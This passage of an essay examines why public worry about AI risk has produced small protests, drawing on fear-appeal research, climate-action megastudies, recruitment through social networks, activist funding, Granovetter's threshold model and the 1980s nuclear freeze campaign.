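Health campaigners have studied fear for longer than protest researchers have. Their leading theory is the extended parallel process model, which Kim Witte published in 1992. It holds that people who receive a frightening message first judge whether the danger is serious and likely to affect them. If not, they ignore the message. If so, they judge whether the recommended response works and whether they can carry it out. People who believe both try to control the danger, for instance by getting vaccinated. Those who doubt either try to control their fear instead. According to *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions*, they may avoid the subject, play it down or reject the message.

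The largest test of frightening messages is *Appealing to Fear*, a meta-analysis by Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015) of 127 papers and 27,372 people. It compares people who saw a frightening message with those who saw a milder one or none. Frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, so the typical person who saw one scored higher than about 61 per cent of the comparison group. The effect was larger when the message described a severe and likely danger, and when it told people what they could do.

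These results support the first half of Witte's theory better than the second. Telling people how to respond helped, but Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear backfired, even without such advice. An earlier meta-analysis, described in the University of Waterloo's *Fear Appeals in Health Communication Campaigns*, came closer to Witte's prediction. It found that threat had an effect only when people felt able to respond, and that feeling able to respond had an effect only when the threat was high. But it included only six studies, so neither finding is decisive.

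Even the larger analysis provides little evidence about emotion itself. Dolores Albarracín, one of its authors, said in Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015) that the studies compared more and less frightening messages, not necessarily frightened and calm people. She advised against relying on fear alone and thought that teaching people the skills they need would usually work better. In some fields, there is also little evidence about what frightened people go on to do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles, only one of which measured behaviour. In that study, the frightening version of a flipchart about tetanus made no difference to how many people had the vaccine.

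Fear is also harder to turn into protest than into vaccination, because a person can get a tetanus shot on her own but cannot abolish nuclear weapons on her own. Campaigners who want frightened people to protest have to persuade them that a remedy exists and that enough others will join in. A similar belief distinguished anti-nuclear activists from other frightened Americans in the 1980s.

### Seventeen ways to promote climate action

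The best experimental evidence on hope and efficacy comes from *A megastudy of behavioral interventions to catalyze public, political, and financial climate* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026). A megastudy tests many methods at once on similar groups of people so that researchers can compare them fairly. This one had 31,324 American participants, roughly matched to the population by age, race and ethnicity, though 60 per cent were women.

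Researchers and campaigners proposed the methods, and the team tested 16 of them alongside one that had done well in an earlier study. Each took about five minutes online. A control group watched a video about tying knots. The team then offered everyone several ways to act on climate change, in random order. Participants could sign up for a newsletter, sign a petition, write a letter that the team would deliver to a politician, or donate money the team had provided. They also said whether they would attend climate marches, talk to people about climate change or move their savings out of banks that finance fossil fuels.

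Goldwert and colleagues combined these actions into scores for public, political and financial advocacy. The table shows how some of the methods did compared with the control group.

| Method | What participants saw or did | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy and emotional benefits | A quiz explaining why climate action works, then a task about making friends through it | Up 10 points on public advocacy and 6 on political advocacy |
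| Purity | Text describing American nature as sacred and pollution as a stain on it | Up 6 points on financial advocacy, with the largest rise in donations |
| Patriotism | Text presenting environmental protection as a defence of the American way of life | The largest rise in letters to politicians |
| Threat, injustice and efficacy | A warning that floods, storms and heat will hurt the poor most, paired with solutions | Weaker than efficacy with emotional benefits |
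| Growing anger | News that 57 per cent of Americans are angry about inaction on climate | An apparent rise in financial advocacy that could be due to chance |
| Shared guilt | Text about America's responsibility for past emissions | No effect on any kind of advocacy |

The efficacy method did best overall. Participants took a quiz on whether sharing videos, writing letters, donating and marching could help. They were then told that these actions could, with the example of the Sunrise Movement, a youth campaign that had pressed for the American climate subsidies of 2022. Next, they recalled a friendship they had formed through climate action, or imagined forming one. Follow-up experiments suggested that most of the effect came from the belief that action works, but that the quiz and the friendship exercise were more effective together than either was alone.

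The promise of friendship resembles Olson's selective incentive, since only people who take part can make friends that way. This may be why it had an effect beyond that of the efficacy message, which gives free riders no reason to take part.

The quiz taught people that four particular actions were useful, and the researchers then offered them those same actions. The method may have succeeded because some participants were simply following the lesson. The threat method had no such advantage, so the comparison doesn't prove that hope beats fear in general. The "growing anger" method mainly told participants about other people's feelings, so it wasn't a direct test of anger either.

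The results also show that far more people commit to marching than march. In the control group, which had just watched a video about knots, 65 per cent committed to attending climate marches, but only about one American in a thousand joined the People's Climate March of 2014. Patriotism did best at getting people to write letters, which they could do on the spot. The reported effect implies that about 47 per cent of the patriotism group wrote one, compared with 41 per cent of the control group.

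Two weeks later, Goldwert and colleagues found no difference between the control group and any of the others. Only about a quarter of the participants replied, so small effects may have persisted undetected. But a campaign can't count on five minutes of encouragement still having an effect a month later. Most methods also had little effect on Republicans. The main exception was the purity method, which raised their financial advocacy by 7 points.

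### Alarm, sharing and clicking

Fear did better in an earlier experiment across 63 countries. Madalina Vlasceanu, who also helped to lead the American megastudy, and her colleagues tested 11 methods on 59,440 people and published the results in *Science Advances* in 2024. Frightening people about the consequences of climate change increased their sharing of information on social media by about 12 per cent, more than any other method. Asking people to write a letter to a child who would read it in the future raised support for climate policies the most, but by less than 3 per cent.

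In the study's more demanding task, participants could search through screens of numbers, and each completed screen funded a real tree. None of the methods made people do more of this, and several made them do less. Fear therefore helped with an act that takes seconds, but not with a boring one that took effort. The task was a private chore, though, so the results may not apply to a march with friends.

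A field trial with Extinction Rebellion suggests a similar use for alarm. LSE's *Tell, don't ask* (2026) describes how the behavioural scientist Ganga Shreedhar and colleagues placed Facebook adverts in the feeds of more than 350,000 people around Birmingham, Cardiff and Oxford, inviting them to register interest in a local talk. The adverts either urged people to act or asked them politely, and they pictured flooding, a protest or a diverse group of people.

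Urging people worked better than asking them in every city and with every picture. The most successful advert combined a picture of flooding with a call not to stand by, and did better than adverts with the protest pictures that Extinction Rebellion normally uses. Shreedhar thinks a polite request sounds wrong beside a picture of an emergency, so people stop believing in the emergency.

This advert's success fits Witte's model, because it paired a threat with something easy to do about it. Fear may look stronger on Facebook than in Goldwert and colleagues' study because an advert has to stop people scrolling past, whereas paid participants are already reading. Alarm may get people's attention, and a sense of efficacy may matter more once they are listening. But the trial counted clicks, and Shreedhar warns that it can't show whether anyone came to the talks. Birmingham had the most clicks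 and Cardiff the fewest, although Cardiff faces a higher risk of flooding, so living near a danger was not enough to make people respond.

### Anger and anxiety

Surveys of climate emotions generally find that anger is more closely linked to activism than anxiety is. In a 2021 study of 5,483 Australians by Samantha Stanley and colleagues, people who were angrier about climate change took more part in climate activism and had better mental health, while those who were more anxious or depressed about it had lower wellbeing. Thea Gregersen and colleagues reported in 2023 that anger was also the emotion most strongly linked to climate activism among Norwegians. Respondents were most often angry about human conduct, such as causing climate change, denying it or failing to act.

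Some surveys cannot separate the emotions. In *Motivational factors predicting pro-environmental policy support and behavioural engagement*, Valentini and Hanel (2025) asked 1,951 people in Britain how angry, worried, disappointed, sad, anxious, fearful and disgusted they felt about climate change and nature. The answers were so closely correlated that the researchers combined them into one score. People with higher scores were more willing to take actions such as signing a petition or joining a local Extinction Rebellion group. Believing that climate change would do great harm was not clearly linked to willingness to act once the researchers accounted for emotion and other factors.

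Valentini and Hanel found that people who thought using less energy would reduce climate change were also more willing to act. They did not ask whether protest would change government policy, so this is only indirect evidence that people are more willing to protest when they expect it to work.

Anger and efficacy are also linked. Da Costa and colleagues report that people who see their own group as strong tend to become angry and want to act, while those who see it as weak tend to become afraid and withdraw. On this view, the same worry may lead to anger or fear depending on how strong the campaign looks. The size of a crowd would then affect how sympathisers feel as well as whether they think it is worth going.

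Hope can encourage people to act or discourage them. Da Costa and colleagues describe research in which hope before a protest, and pride after it, made people more likely to take part again. But they note that people are less angry about an injustice if they expect it to improve without their help. After the test ban treaty of 1963, hope of that kind probably helped to end the protests. Hope brings people out when they believe that things will improve if, and only if, they act.

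For AI, the most direct evidence comes from Social Change Lab's British trial, which found that anger was more closely linked to willingness to act than fear was. The lab randomly assigned the arguments, but not the emotions, so people already inclined to campaign may have been more likely to get angry. Still, the finding agrees with the climate surveys and the meta-analyses of protest. It also helps explain why AI in warfare worried participants most but was not the subject that made them most willing to act.

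### Is there anyone to blame for AI?

If anger needs a target, a danger that nobody caused should produce little protest. An asteroid on course for the Earth would frighten people, but they would have no one to be angry with unless a government refused to deflect it. Activists in the 1980s also differed from survivalists in holding governments responsible for the nuclear danger.

Da Costa and colleagues list four conditions for the kind of grievance that leads to protest. People must care about what they are losing, believe the situation won't improve without intervention, not blame themselves, and think the process causing the loss is illegitimate. People who fear losing their jobs to AI often don't meet the third condition. The Americans in Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, for example, thought retraining was their own responsibility. Hollywood's writers met all four conditions.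 They could blame the studios, and their union could demand a contract that limited the use of AI.

Climate campaigners can find a target even though nearly everybody in a rich country adds to emissions. In Goldwert and colleagues' megastudy, a message about this shared guilt had no effect. One of the more successful methods was a talk by a scientist who said that the oil company BP had popularised the idea of a personal carbon footprint to draw attention away from big polluters. The talk also urged people to organise, so the two methods differed in more than whom they blamed, but the contrast suggests that blaming particular polluters moves people more than blaming everyone.

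By that standard, the danger from AI has identifiable wrongdoers. A few companies are building the most capable models, and protesters can name their chief executives and march to their offices. This makes it easier to say who is responsible for AI than for climate change.

It is less clear whom to be angry at when the warning is about extinction. Neither the harm nor the system that would cause it exists yet, so people have to be angry that someone is risking their lives. Company leaders often say that they share the worry but can't stop alone because their rivals would overtake them. Stop the AI Race partly accepts this excuse by demanding a conditional pause, which may make its demand more reasonable and the companies harder to hate.

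Efficacy is a bigger weakness. In 1983, opponents of the missiles could ask the Dutch government to refuse them, and it had the power to do so. Halting AI training would need agreement between rival companies, and probably between the United States and China. In Witte's model, people who feel they can do nothing about AI, as the truck driver Ron Theusch does, start managing their fear. A frightening message about extinction would need to include a believable first step, and a local meeting or a letter to a politician may work better than an international treaty.

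Group identity is also hard to build around extinction, because it threatens everyone. Nurses facing a pay cut know who belongs to their group and who doesn't, but "humanity" has no obvious outsiders apart from the machines. Campaigners can draw the line between the public and the companies, although many company employees share the campaigners' fears.

The meta-analyses also suggest that people respond more readily to particular events and decisions than to lasting conditions. In the 2008 analysis, the correlation between injustice and protest was 0.41 for specific complaints, such as higher tuition fees or a wind farm planned nearby, and 0.28 for complaints about conditions built into society, such as discrimination against women. For efficacy, the figures were 0.39 and 0.25. The steady progress of AI is more like a lasting condition, whereas a company's decision to release a particular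 model gives people something specific to oppose.

Moral conviction may be the best motive for campaigners who want to keep extinction at the centre of their message. Someone who thinks it is wrong to gamble with everyone's lives doesn't need to belong to an injured group to act. Agostini and van Zomeren found that all four motives also apply to people who act in solidarity with a disadvantaged group they don't belong to. Someone with that conviction may even march without much hope of winning. But few people yet hold a strong moral view about training AI models.

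## Who turns up, and who asked them?

Someone who is angry about AI and believes protest works may still stay home from a march because nobody has asked her to go. According to the organisation account, most worried people lack such an invitation.

### Friends and invitations

In 1980 the sociologists David Snow, Louis Zurcher and Sheldon Ekland-Olson gathered studies of how people had joined religious and political movements. In every case but one, most members had joined through friends, relatives or other people they knew. The exception was Hare Krishna, which approached strangers in public places. That makes sense, because it expected members to give up most ties to outsiders, which left them few outside friends to recruit.

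These studies looked only at people who joined. Many people have a friend in a movement and never join it, so a fair test has to include people who stayed away. Doug McAdam did this using the records of Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign that took northern students, most of them white, to Mississippi to register Black voters. He compared the application forms of 720 people who went with those of 239 who withdrew after being accepted.

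The applicants who went and the quarter who dropped out both strongly supported the cause, so their beliefs can't explain the difference. Those who went belonged to more organisations, had done more civil rights work and were far more likely to have close friends who were also going. McAdam traced the friendships through the application forms, which asked applicants to name people they wanted the project to keep informed. The applicants filled in the forms before they went, so they can't have made these friends in Mississippi.

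Three civil rights workers were murdered as Freedom Summer began, and joining a Saturday march through London takes much less courage. Friends can also hold people back. In a later paper, McAdam and Ronnelle Paulsen concluded that a friend's example mattered most when it supported an identity the person already valued. For example, a student who saw herself as a Christian would be more likely to go if her congregation thought Christians should.

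Alan Schussman and Sarah Soule found in 2005 that being asked was the strongest predictor of whether Americans had protested. Organisers tend to ask people who seem likely to agree, so the invitation itself explains only part of this link. But it would still explain much of the difference in turnout between the movements. If every committed member asks ten people and one in five comes, a group with 100 members brings 200 people and a group with 100,000 brings 200,000, even with the public equally worried in both cases.

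Those are roughly the sizes of PauseAI UK's reliable support in 2026 and CND's membership in the mid-1980s. Friends overlap, so the real figures would be lower. CND also gained most of those members during the wave of protest, so its growth was part of the mobilisation and can't fully explain it. It is more useful to ask which organisations already existed before the crowds formed.

### Churches, doctors and schools

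The main organiser of the 1983 march in The Hague was the Interchurch Peace Council, which Catholic and Protestant churches had set up in 1966. It began a campaign against nuclear weapons in 1977 and built up several hundred local groups. By 1983, opponents of the missiles could hear about the march in church and travel to it with neighbours.

Two Protestant peace organisations called the Bonn demonstration of October 1981, which drew about 300,000 people. In Britain a cathedral canon, John Collins, chaired CND in its early years, and a Catholic priest, Bruce Kent, ran it in the early 1980s. CND also had sections for Christians, trade unionists and students, so people could join alongside others like themselves.

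The American campaign to freeze nuclear weapons began with a proposal that the arms control researcher Randall Forsberg wrote in 1980. Quaker and other religious peace groups spread it, and New England towns voted on it at their annual meetings. Physicians for Social Responsibility held public events describing what one bomb would do to the audience's city. AI campaigners now look back to this movement. *Freeze AI!* (Lovely, 2026) drew lessons from it, and Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* invited people to walk out as others had in 1982. The New York rally that year followed years of parish and town meetings, which a walkout can't reproduce in a few weeks.

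The school strikes also depended on places where people already met. Pupils see each other every day, and a strike is easy to join when half the class is going. Environmental organisations such as 350.org and Greenpeace helped coordinate and publicise the strikes of September 2019. The leader of Verdi, one of Germany's largest unions, encouraged its members to take part. New York City's education department let its 1.1 million pupils miss lessons if their parents agreed, which removed one obstacle for those who wanted to go.

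### Who came to the nuclear and climate protests

Organisations reach people like their own members. In *Middle Class Radicalism* (1968), Frank Parkin found that CND's middle-class supporters worked mostly in teaching, the church, welfare and the arts, and rarely in business. Many of the young marchers had parents who sympathised with the cause.

Mattias Wahlström and colleagues surveyed participants in the school strikes of 15 March 2019 in 13 European cities. They handed out survey invitations in the crowds and received about 1,900 replies. Around two-thirds of the school pupils who answered were girls, about seven in ten had a parent with a university education, and well over a third had never demonstrated before. Friends and schoolmates played the largest part in recruiting young people.

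The strikes reached beyond experienced protesters but still drew mostly on educated families. The figures may overstate the share of educated families, since educated people are probably more willing to fill in a university questionnaire. The figures also come from one day in the movement's early months.

Clare Saunders, Brian Doherty and Graeme Hayes (2020) studied the people who joined Extinction Rebellion's London protests in April and October 2019. About 85 per cent had a degree or were studying for one, and roughly two-thirds described themselves as middle class. Many had little experience of protest. Extinction Rebellion asked people to risk arrest, which is easier for someone with savings, secure work and confidence dealing with the police.

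Neither climate protest drew a cross-section of the public, yet the school strikes became enormous. AI campaigns can therefore grow without recruiting every kind of person, but they need a large population that is easy to reach, as pupils were in 2019.

### A movement that began with experts

The campaign against extinction from AI began among researchers, and its members avoided publicity for years. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes people in the field working privately with executives and policymakers, partly because they feared that public attention would start a race to build superintelligence. The fear had some basis, since Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* warned of the danger from AI but also helped inspire the founding of OpenAI.

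The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade persuading elite institutions to take the danger of AI seriously. The donors paid to train people who went to work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and government. Their spending did not create local branches, so there was no equivalent of the Dutch parish groups when AI became front-page news.

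Some people in the field think it should stay that way. The commentator Anton Leicht told Transformer that the field's strongest assets were expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and worried that a badly run popular movement could ruin both. Others, including Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, have turned to the public after years of regarding mass persuasion as a distraction.

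Much of this new effort goes into online video. The Future of Life Institute, an American charity, planned to spend $100,000 a month on people who make content about AI safety. ControlAI's own YouTube videos had drawn about 8,000 views in total when one paid collaboration with an established creator drew 1.6 million. Such videos can reach far more strangers than a parish meeting, but they don't give viewers anyone to march with, and a creator can't notice, as a neighbour would, that somebody failed to turn up.

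John Sherman, a former television producer who now campaigns on AI, told Transformer that the movement needed "an army of surrogates who are regular people" to talk to their own communities. Snow and his colleagues would probably have given the same advice.

### What protest groups have to work with

PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year to run, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*. PauseAI Global had paid for everything until 2026, when it told its national branches to raise their own money and promised to support the UK branch only until the end of June. PauseAI UK then appealed for donations, saying it had about three months' money left. It had raised around £13,000 from individuals in two months, roughly four-fifths of its spending in that time.

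The independent American branch also has a small budget. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session with the branch's founder, Elmore put salaries at $260,000 a year and events at no more than $15,000. Since these groups spend most of their money on staff, a shortage of funds leaves fewer people to phone volunteers and answer newcomers.

The Future of Life Institute's monthly budget for creators is close to what PauseAI UK spends in a year. Leading the Future, a network of campaign funds that supports the AI industry, claimed to have raised $140 million, about a thousand times either amount. Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel (2025) estimate that civic safety groups receive less than 0.1 per cent of global AI funding. This share exaggerates how poorly funded the groups are, because most AI funding pays for chips, buildings and engineers. If the total were $300 billion, 0.1 per cent would be $300 million,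 enough to fund more than 2,000 groups the size of PauseAI UK.

Money is also a poor measure of how many people a group can call on. Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, said in early 2026 that about 20 volunteers gave more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 would reliably come to an event. The group hopes for 10,000 volunteers who each give about five hours a month. Miller put the chance of reaching that goal before AI transforms society at 20 per cent with the current staff and 50 per cent with a staff of ten.

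PauseAI UK expects advances in AI to be the main cause of its growth, but Miller's experience suggests that organising matters at least as much. When a commenter pointed out that the February 2025 protest was unusually small, he explained that he had been busy and had put far less work into it, and that attendance was always strongly correlated with the work spent on organising. AI kept improving that month as in any other, so its progress can't explain the dip.

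PauseAI UK finds that people sign up for a conference more readily than for a protest, so it holds the two close together and invites the conference audience to march. By the time people receive that second invitation, they have met others who are going.

### Climate activists and new recruits

Experienced activists have moved into AI protest from other causes. Frieda Lurken came to Pull the Plug from Extinction Rebellion. Her co-founder, Harry Atkinson, had been a story editor in the film industry, though, Transformer reports. Extinction Rebellion UK has recommended both Pull the Plug and PauseAI to its supporters. According to Formosa Deportiva, the four people who planned to disrupt the London dinner in October included a former climate protester and a campaigner who knew the anti-nuclear movement.

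Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike over climate change in 2022, and did so again three years later outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. According to *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026), Reichstadter met Sam Kirchner through PauseAI, and the two wanted to use civil disobedience, which PauseAI doesn't allow. Reichstadter helped found a separate group, Stop AI. His 2025 hunger strike also prompted Michaël Trazzi to begin one in London.

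This is recruitment through networks, but it has mostly brought in organisers. PauseAI UK says a large fraction of its members have never campaigned before. It sees this as a strength because it makes the group more attractive to journalists and to people who dislike politics. But many of the first-time climate protesters in 2019 came with their schoolmates, while someone who finds PauseAI through a search engine may know nobody there.

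Pull the Plug has borrowed several methods from older movements. Its sign-up form for the December march, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, let people choose a climate, trade union, student, anti-racist or LGBTQ+ bloc. The campaign also offered buses that groups of friends could book for whatever they could afford, and an evening of placard-making with free food. These address the last two steps in the Hague study by giving people company and a way to get there. Only hundreds came, which suggests that the losses happened earlier, among people the campaign never reached.

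Irreplaceable tried to bring in whole organisations. Its October walkout had 18 partners, including the Women's March, the consumer group Public Citizen, the Sunrise Movement and the union National Nurses United. At Florida A&M University, students organised with Dream Defenders, an existing racial justice group, and talked mainly about surveillance (WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout*). The organiser at the Colorado School of Mines was an environmental engineering student who saw AI as a threat to climate justice (Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins*).

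Yet the reported crowds were in the dozens. A partner can lend its logo without asking its members to do anything, and an organisation that sends one email has done far less than a church that preached against the missiles for years. Supporters of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Bodies like these backed the nuclear marches, but so far the declaration's supporters have only signed a text. Irreplaceable doesn't plan to bring unions, faith leaders and parents together until 2027 (*Our Plan*).

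Evidence on who attends AI protests comes mostly from reporters' impressions. Transformer described the marchers in San Francisco in March 2026 as mostly men and nearly all white. In July Hindustan Times reported that university students, people from the AI industry and longtime residents took part. The marchers Transformer spoke to in London in February, including picture-book illustrators, hadn't been following that week's dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, so the invitation had reached beyond people who read AI news. At the December march ETV Bharat interviewed a bookkeeper who was angry about jobs, farmland and the concentration of wealth.

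Reporters choose people who stand out or speak well, so these accounts can't show what share of a crowd works in AI or came with a friend. Handing out leaflets like those Wahlström and colleagues used could be a cheap way to measure both.

### Donors and the charge of astroturfing

Critics of these groups say a few rich people are paying for a movement presented as spontaneous, a practice known as astroturfing. Many of the donors are connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of the technology.

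Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* reports that Irreplaceable advertised for student organisers at $2,000 a week and hasn't named its donors. One of its strategists also works for the Center for AI Safety. Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026) reports that the centre also lent start-up money to Humans First, a group that calls itself conservative, and that the centre's staff were the group's first employees. Townhall supports Trump's AI policy and was attacking an opponent of it, but the claims about the loan and the staff came from NBC News and from company records that Fox News examined.

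According to its organisers, Pull the Plug also has an anonymous donor who works in the AI industry. The group says its income comes from memberships, foundations and individuals, which could include this donor. But a group that demands public control of AI companies invites suspicion if it won't name a backer from the industry.

Paid organisers don't make a movement fake. The student organisation behind much of Freedom Summer paid its field workers about $10 a week, and McCarthy and Zald thought all movements needed somebody to gather resources. Before Irreplaceable existed, most Americans told pollsters that AI was moving too fast, so the donors didn't invent the worry. The fairer criticism is that donors influence which worries get an organiser. Early investors in Anthropic, such as Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, have also been among the AI safety movement's largest donors. Daniel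 Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many people in the movement risked being too close to the companies to propose anything that would hurt them.

The money has brought out few marchers in any case. Irreplaceable aimed to hold walkouts at more than 100 colleges but reached 50 cities and campuses. Organisers can invite more people, but they can't create the long-standing relationships that make an invitation hard to refuse.

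### How one person can stop a riot

People also decide whether to join by watching what others do. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might begin. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before they join. One person has a threshold of 0, the next a threshold of 1, the next 2, and so on up to 99. The first breaks a window. The second sees one rioter and joins, the third sees two and joins, until all 100 are rioting.

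If one person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first person still breaks the window, but nobody follows because everybody else is waiting for at least two rioters. The two crowds are almost identical, yet a reporter would describe a violent mob in one square and a lone vandal in the other.

The same thing can happen when most people have thresholds close to the average. Suppose the average person will join once 25 per cent of people have, and thresholds follow a bell curve. If the standard deviation is 12 percentage points, 1.9 per cent of people start unprompted. Others follow them, bringing the total to 2.7 per cent, then 3.2, and it stalls at about 4. If the standard deviation is 13 points, 2.7 per cent start, and the total keeps climbing until nearly everyone has joined. Granovetter found this kind of sudden jump, which happens because slightly more people need little encouragement.

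The economist Timur Kuran used thresholds in 1989 to explain why revolutions take everyone by surprise. People who hate a government often pretend to support it, and each drops the pretence once enough others have done so. Because their opposition is hidden, a small event may set off a chain reaction that neither rulers nor rebels expected. The idea of hidden opposition fits AI badly, since most people openly tell pollsters they are worried. It may fit employees of AI companies better, because they have careers to protect.

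A serious weakness of thresholds as an explanation is that no one can measure them beforehand, and some set of thresholds would fit any turnout. People also don't treat everyone in a crowd alike. Granovetter allowed for this by giving a friend's decision more weight than a stranger's, so a march of 50 might attract someone who knows ten of the marchers. Still, the model is a good reason not to take a small crowd as proof of little public concern.

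### The march that needs 100,000 promises

On the website for Soares and Yudkowsky's book, people can pledge to march in Washington for an international treaty banning superintelligence. The pledge takes effect only if 100,000 people make it. The organisers will then set a date and aim to give at least a month's notice. If too few people sign up, they will put their effort into other strategies. *March to Stop Superintelligence*, the page explaining the pledge, justifies the threshold by saying that large marches can be very powerful while small ones "can send the wrong message".

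The pledge solves the problem in Granovetter's square because nobody has to go second. Suppose the people in the second crowd could promise to act only if at least 50 of them promised. Everyone with a threshold of 49 or less can safely sign, because each will have 49 companions, and there are exactly 50 such people. Once they act, the person with a threshold of 50 joins, then the next, until all 100 have joined.

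A pledge removes the fear of marching almost alone, but a free rider can still stay home and let the other 99,999 march. Some people who sign will also fail to turn up, as a quarter of Freedom Summer's accepted applicants did. If the same share dropped out, 100,000 pledges would produce 75,000 marchers. People also have to hear about the pledge before they can sign it, so somebody still has to ask them.

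At the end of May 2026, 1,056 people had pledged, about 1 per cent of the 100,000 target, and 1,896 had asked the organisers to notify them. The break-ins and Jacob Coxon's resignation came later and may have raised the total. If pledges doubled every seven months, the rate PauseAI UK reports for its marches, they would reach 100,000 in spring 2030. The signatures on the 2025 statement against superintelligence show that there are enough sympathisers in principle, though many live far from Washington.

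The alternative is to hold small marches and let each one draw more people to the next. The best example is Leipzig in East Germany, where St Nicholas Church had held weekly prayers for peace since the early 1980s, at first in response to the arms race. In autumn 1989 the Monday gatherings grew from several thousand people in late September to about 70,000 on 9 October, and to hundreds of thousands by the end of the month. Each peaceful Monday showed people that it was safe to come. London marchers have less to fear from the police, so a successful march there should reassure fewer people about the next one.

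Small marches also give stewards practice, help newcomers make friends to return with, and give organisers a list of people to invite again. People who can't fly to Washington can take a bus to a local march. Thunberg was the only participant in her first strike, and the low turnout didn't harm her cause.

A defender of the pledge can reply that a march of 10,000 may take nearly as much work as one of 100,000, because both need people from outside the existing circle. They can add that famous supporters will lend their names only so often. Small crowds can also attract ridicule. After Humans First held thinly attended protests in July 2026, the Innovation Council, a pro-industry group, posted that people weren't buying the "movement", and Townhall repeated it. The AI marches give mixed evidence, since London's have grown and San Francisco's haven't.

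Most of this evidence favours building up through small marches. The pledge depends on 100,000 strangers being enough reason to go, whereas Freedom Summer's volunteers went largely because of a few people they knew. A campaign could combine the two methods by promising a march in Leeds once 300 people there had signed. By then, many of them would have heard about it from each other.

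## How much depends on the demand, the coalition and political allies?

People invited to march usually want to know what the marchers are asking for and whether anybody in power might agree. According to the political account, the answers explain why similar levels of worry produce very different crowds. The American campaign to freeze nuclear weapons is a good test of this because it began when peace groups changed one detail of a demand they were already making.

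### One sentence about nuclear weapons

In 1979 several American peace groups wanted the United States to stop producing and deploying nuclear weapons. That December Randall Forsberg told activists at a meeting to ask the Soviet Union to stop as well, and predicted that the great majority of Americans would then agree. Her proposal, which the groups published in April 1980, called for "a mutual freeze on the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons".

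The word "mutual" answered the objection that the Soviet Union would keep building weapons while America stopped. Supporters could explain the idea in a sentence without knowing anything about missiles. Meyer observes that movements grow around demands simple enough to fit on a placard.

Forsberg planned to win over peace groups first, then large interest groups and the general public, and only then to bring the nuclear freeze into elections, according to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. Local supporters moved faster, putting the freeze on the ballot in western Massachusetts in November 1980, where 59 of the 62 towns that voted on it were in favour. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed it. A few dozen neighbours could organise and win a town vote, which gave them a reason to keep meeting even though the vote couldn't stop the arms race.

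That autumn, campaigners put the freeze on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties, which together held about a third of the American electorate. It won in nine of the states and all but three of the cities and counties. Nuclear Watch New Mexico counts 10.7 million votes in favour out of about 18 million. *The Freeze Down South* (Roach and Tullos, 1983) gives more than 11 million votes in favour.

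In Wisconsin 76 per cent voted yes, according to Ballotpedia's *Wisconsin International Nuclear Weapons Reduction Negotiations Advisory Question (September 1982)*. Arizona was the only state to vote no. Its measure would also have created an annual Peace Sunday (Ballotpedia's *Arizona Proposition 201, Peace Sunday and Nuclear Weapons Freeze Initiative (1982)*), and that may have cost it some votes. But Arizonans may instead have shared President Reagan's view, reported at the time in The Christian Science Monitor's *A strong vote for nuclear freeze*, that a freeze would leave the United States permanently behind.

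Voting takes much less effort than marching, so these results mostly measure agreement. The volunteers are better evidence of mobilisation. Oregon's campaign had four paid staff and otherwise relied on volunteers, some of them from churches and environmental groups.

### Talk of winning a nuclear war

The campaign's demand helped it, but so did political circumstances. Meyer (1990), in *A Winter of Discontent*, argues that changes in nuclear politics and policy gave the movement its opening. Reagan took office in 1981 promising a military build-up. In the 1970s the Pentagon had aimed for "sufficiency", but Caspar Weinberger, the new defense secretary, told Congress that America needed enough nuclear strength to "prevail" in a conflict. Another Pentagon official, T. K. Jones, told a journalist that people could survive a nuclear war by digging a hole and covering it with doors and earth.

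Remarks like these frightened people and gave them somebody to be angry with. They also pushed experts towards the campaign. Meyer (2012), in *Froze and reversed the nuclear arms race?*, describes the campaign's core as a mixture of radical pacifists and arms control specialists who had lost their influence in government.

In March 1982 Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, announced that they would introduce a freeze resolution in Congress. Supporters now had a specific vote to lobby for, and Republican voters could see that a senator from their party backed it. The White House responded by sending officials round the country to criticise the freeze. Reagan claimed that foreign agents had helped start the campaign, a claim the FBI later contradicted. But in April 1982 he also began saying that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought.

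The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983, but the Republican-controlled Senate defeated a similar one. The Democrats adopted the freeze for the 1984 presidential election, which Reagan won easily. By then he had announced plans for a missile shield, which the demand to stop making nuclear weapons barely addressed. News coverage fell after 1983, and the campaign shrank.

It is hard to separate the appeal of the demand from the alarm about Reagan, because the campaign and the alarm grew together. The proposal probably had some appeal of its own, since Massachusetts voters backed it on the day Reagan was elected, before his officials had said anything about prevailing in a nuclear war. But Dutch campaigners drew a far larger share of their population with a demand that wasn't mutual and needed only their own government's consent. This suggests that a good demand is one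 suited to whoever has the power to grant it.

### Open and closed governments

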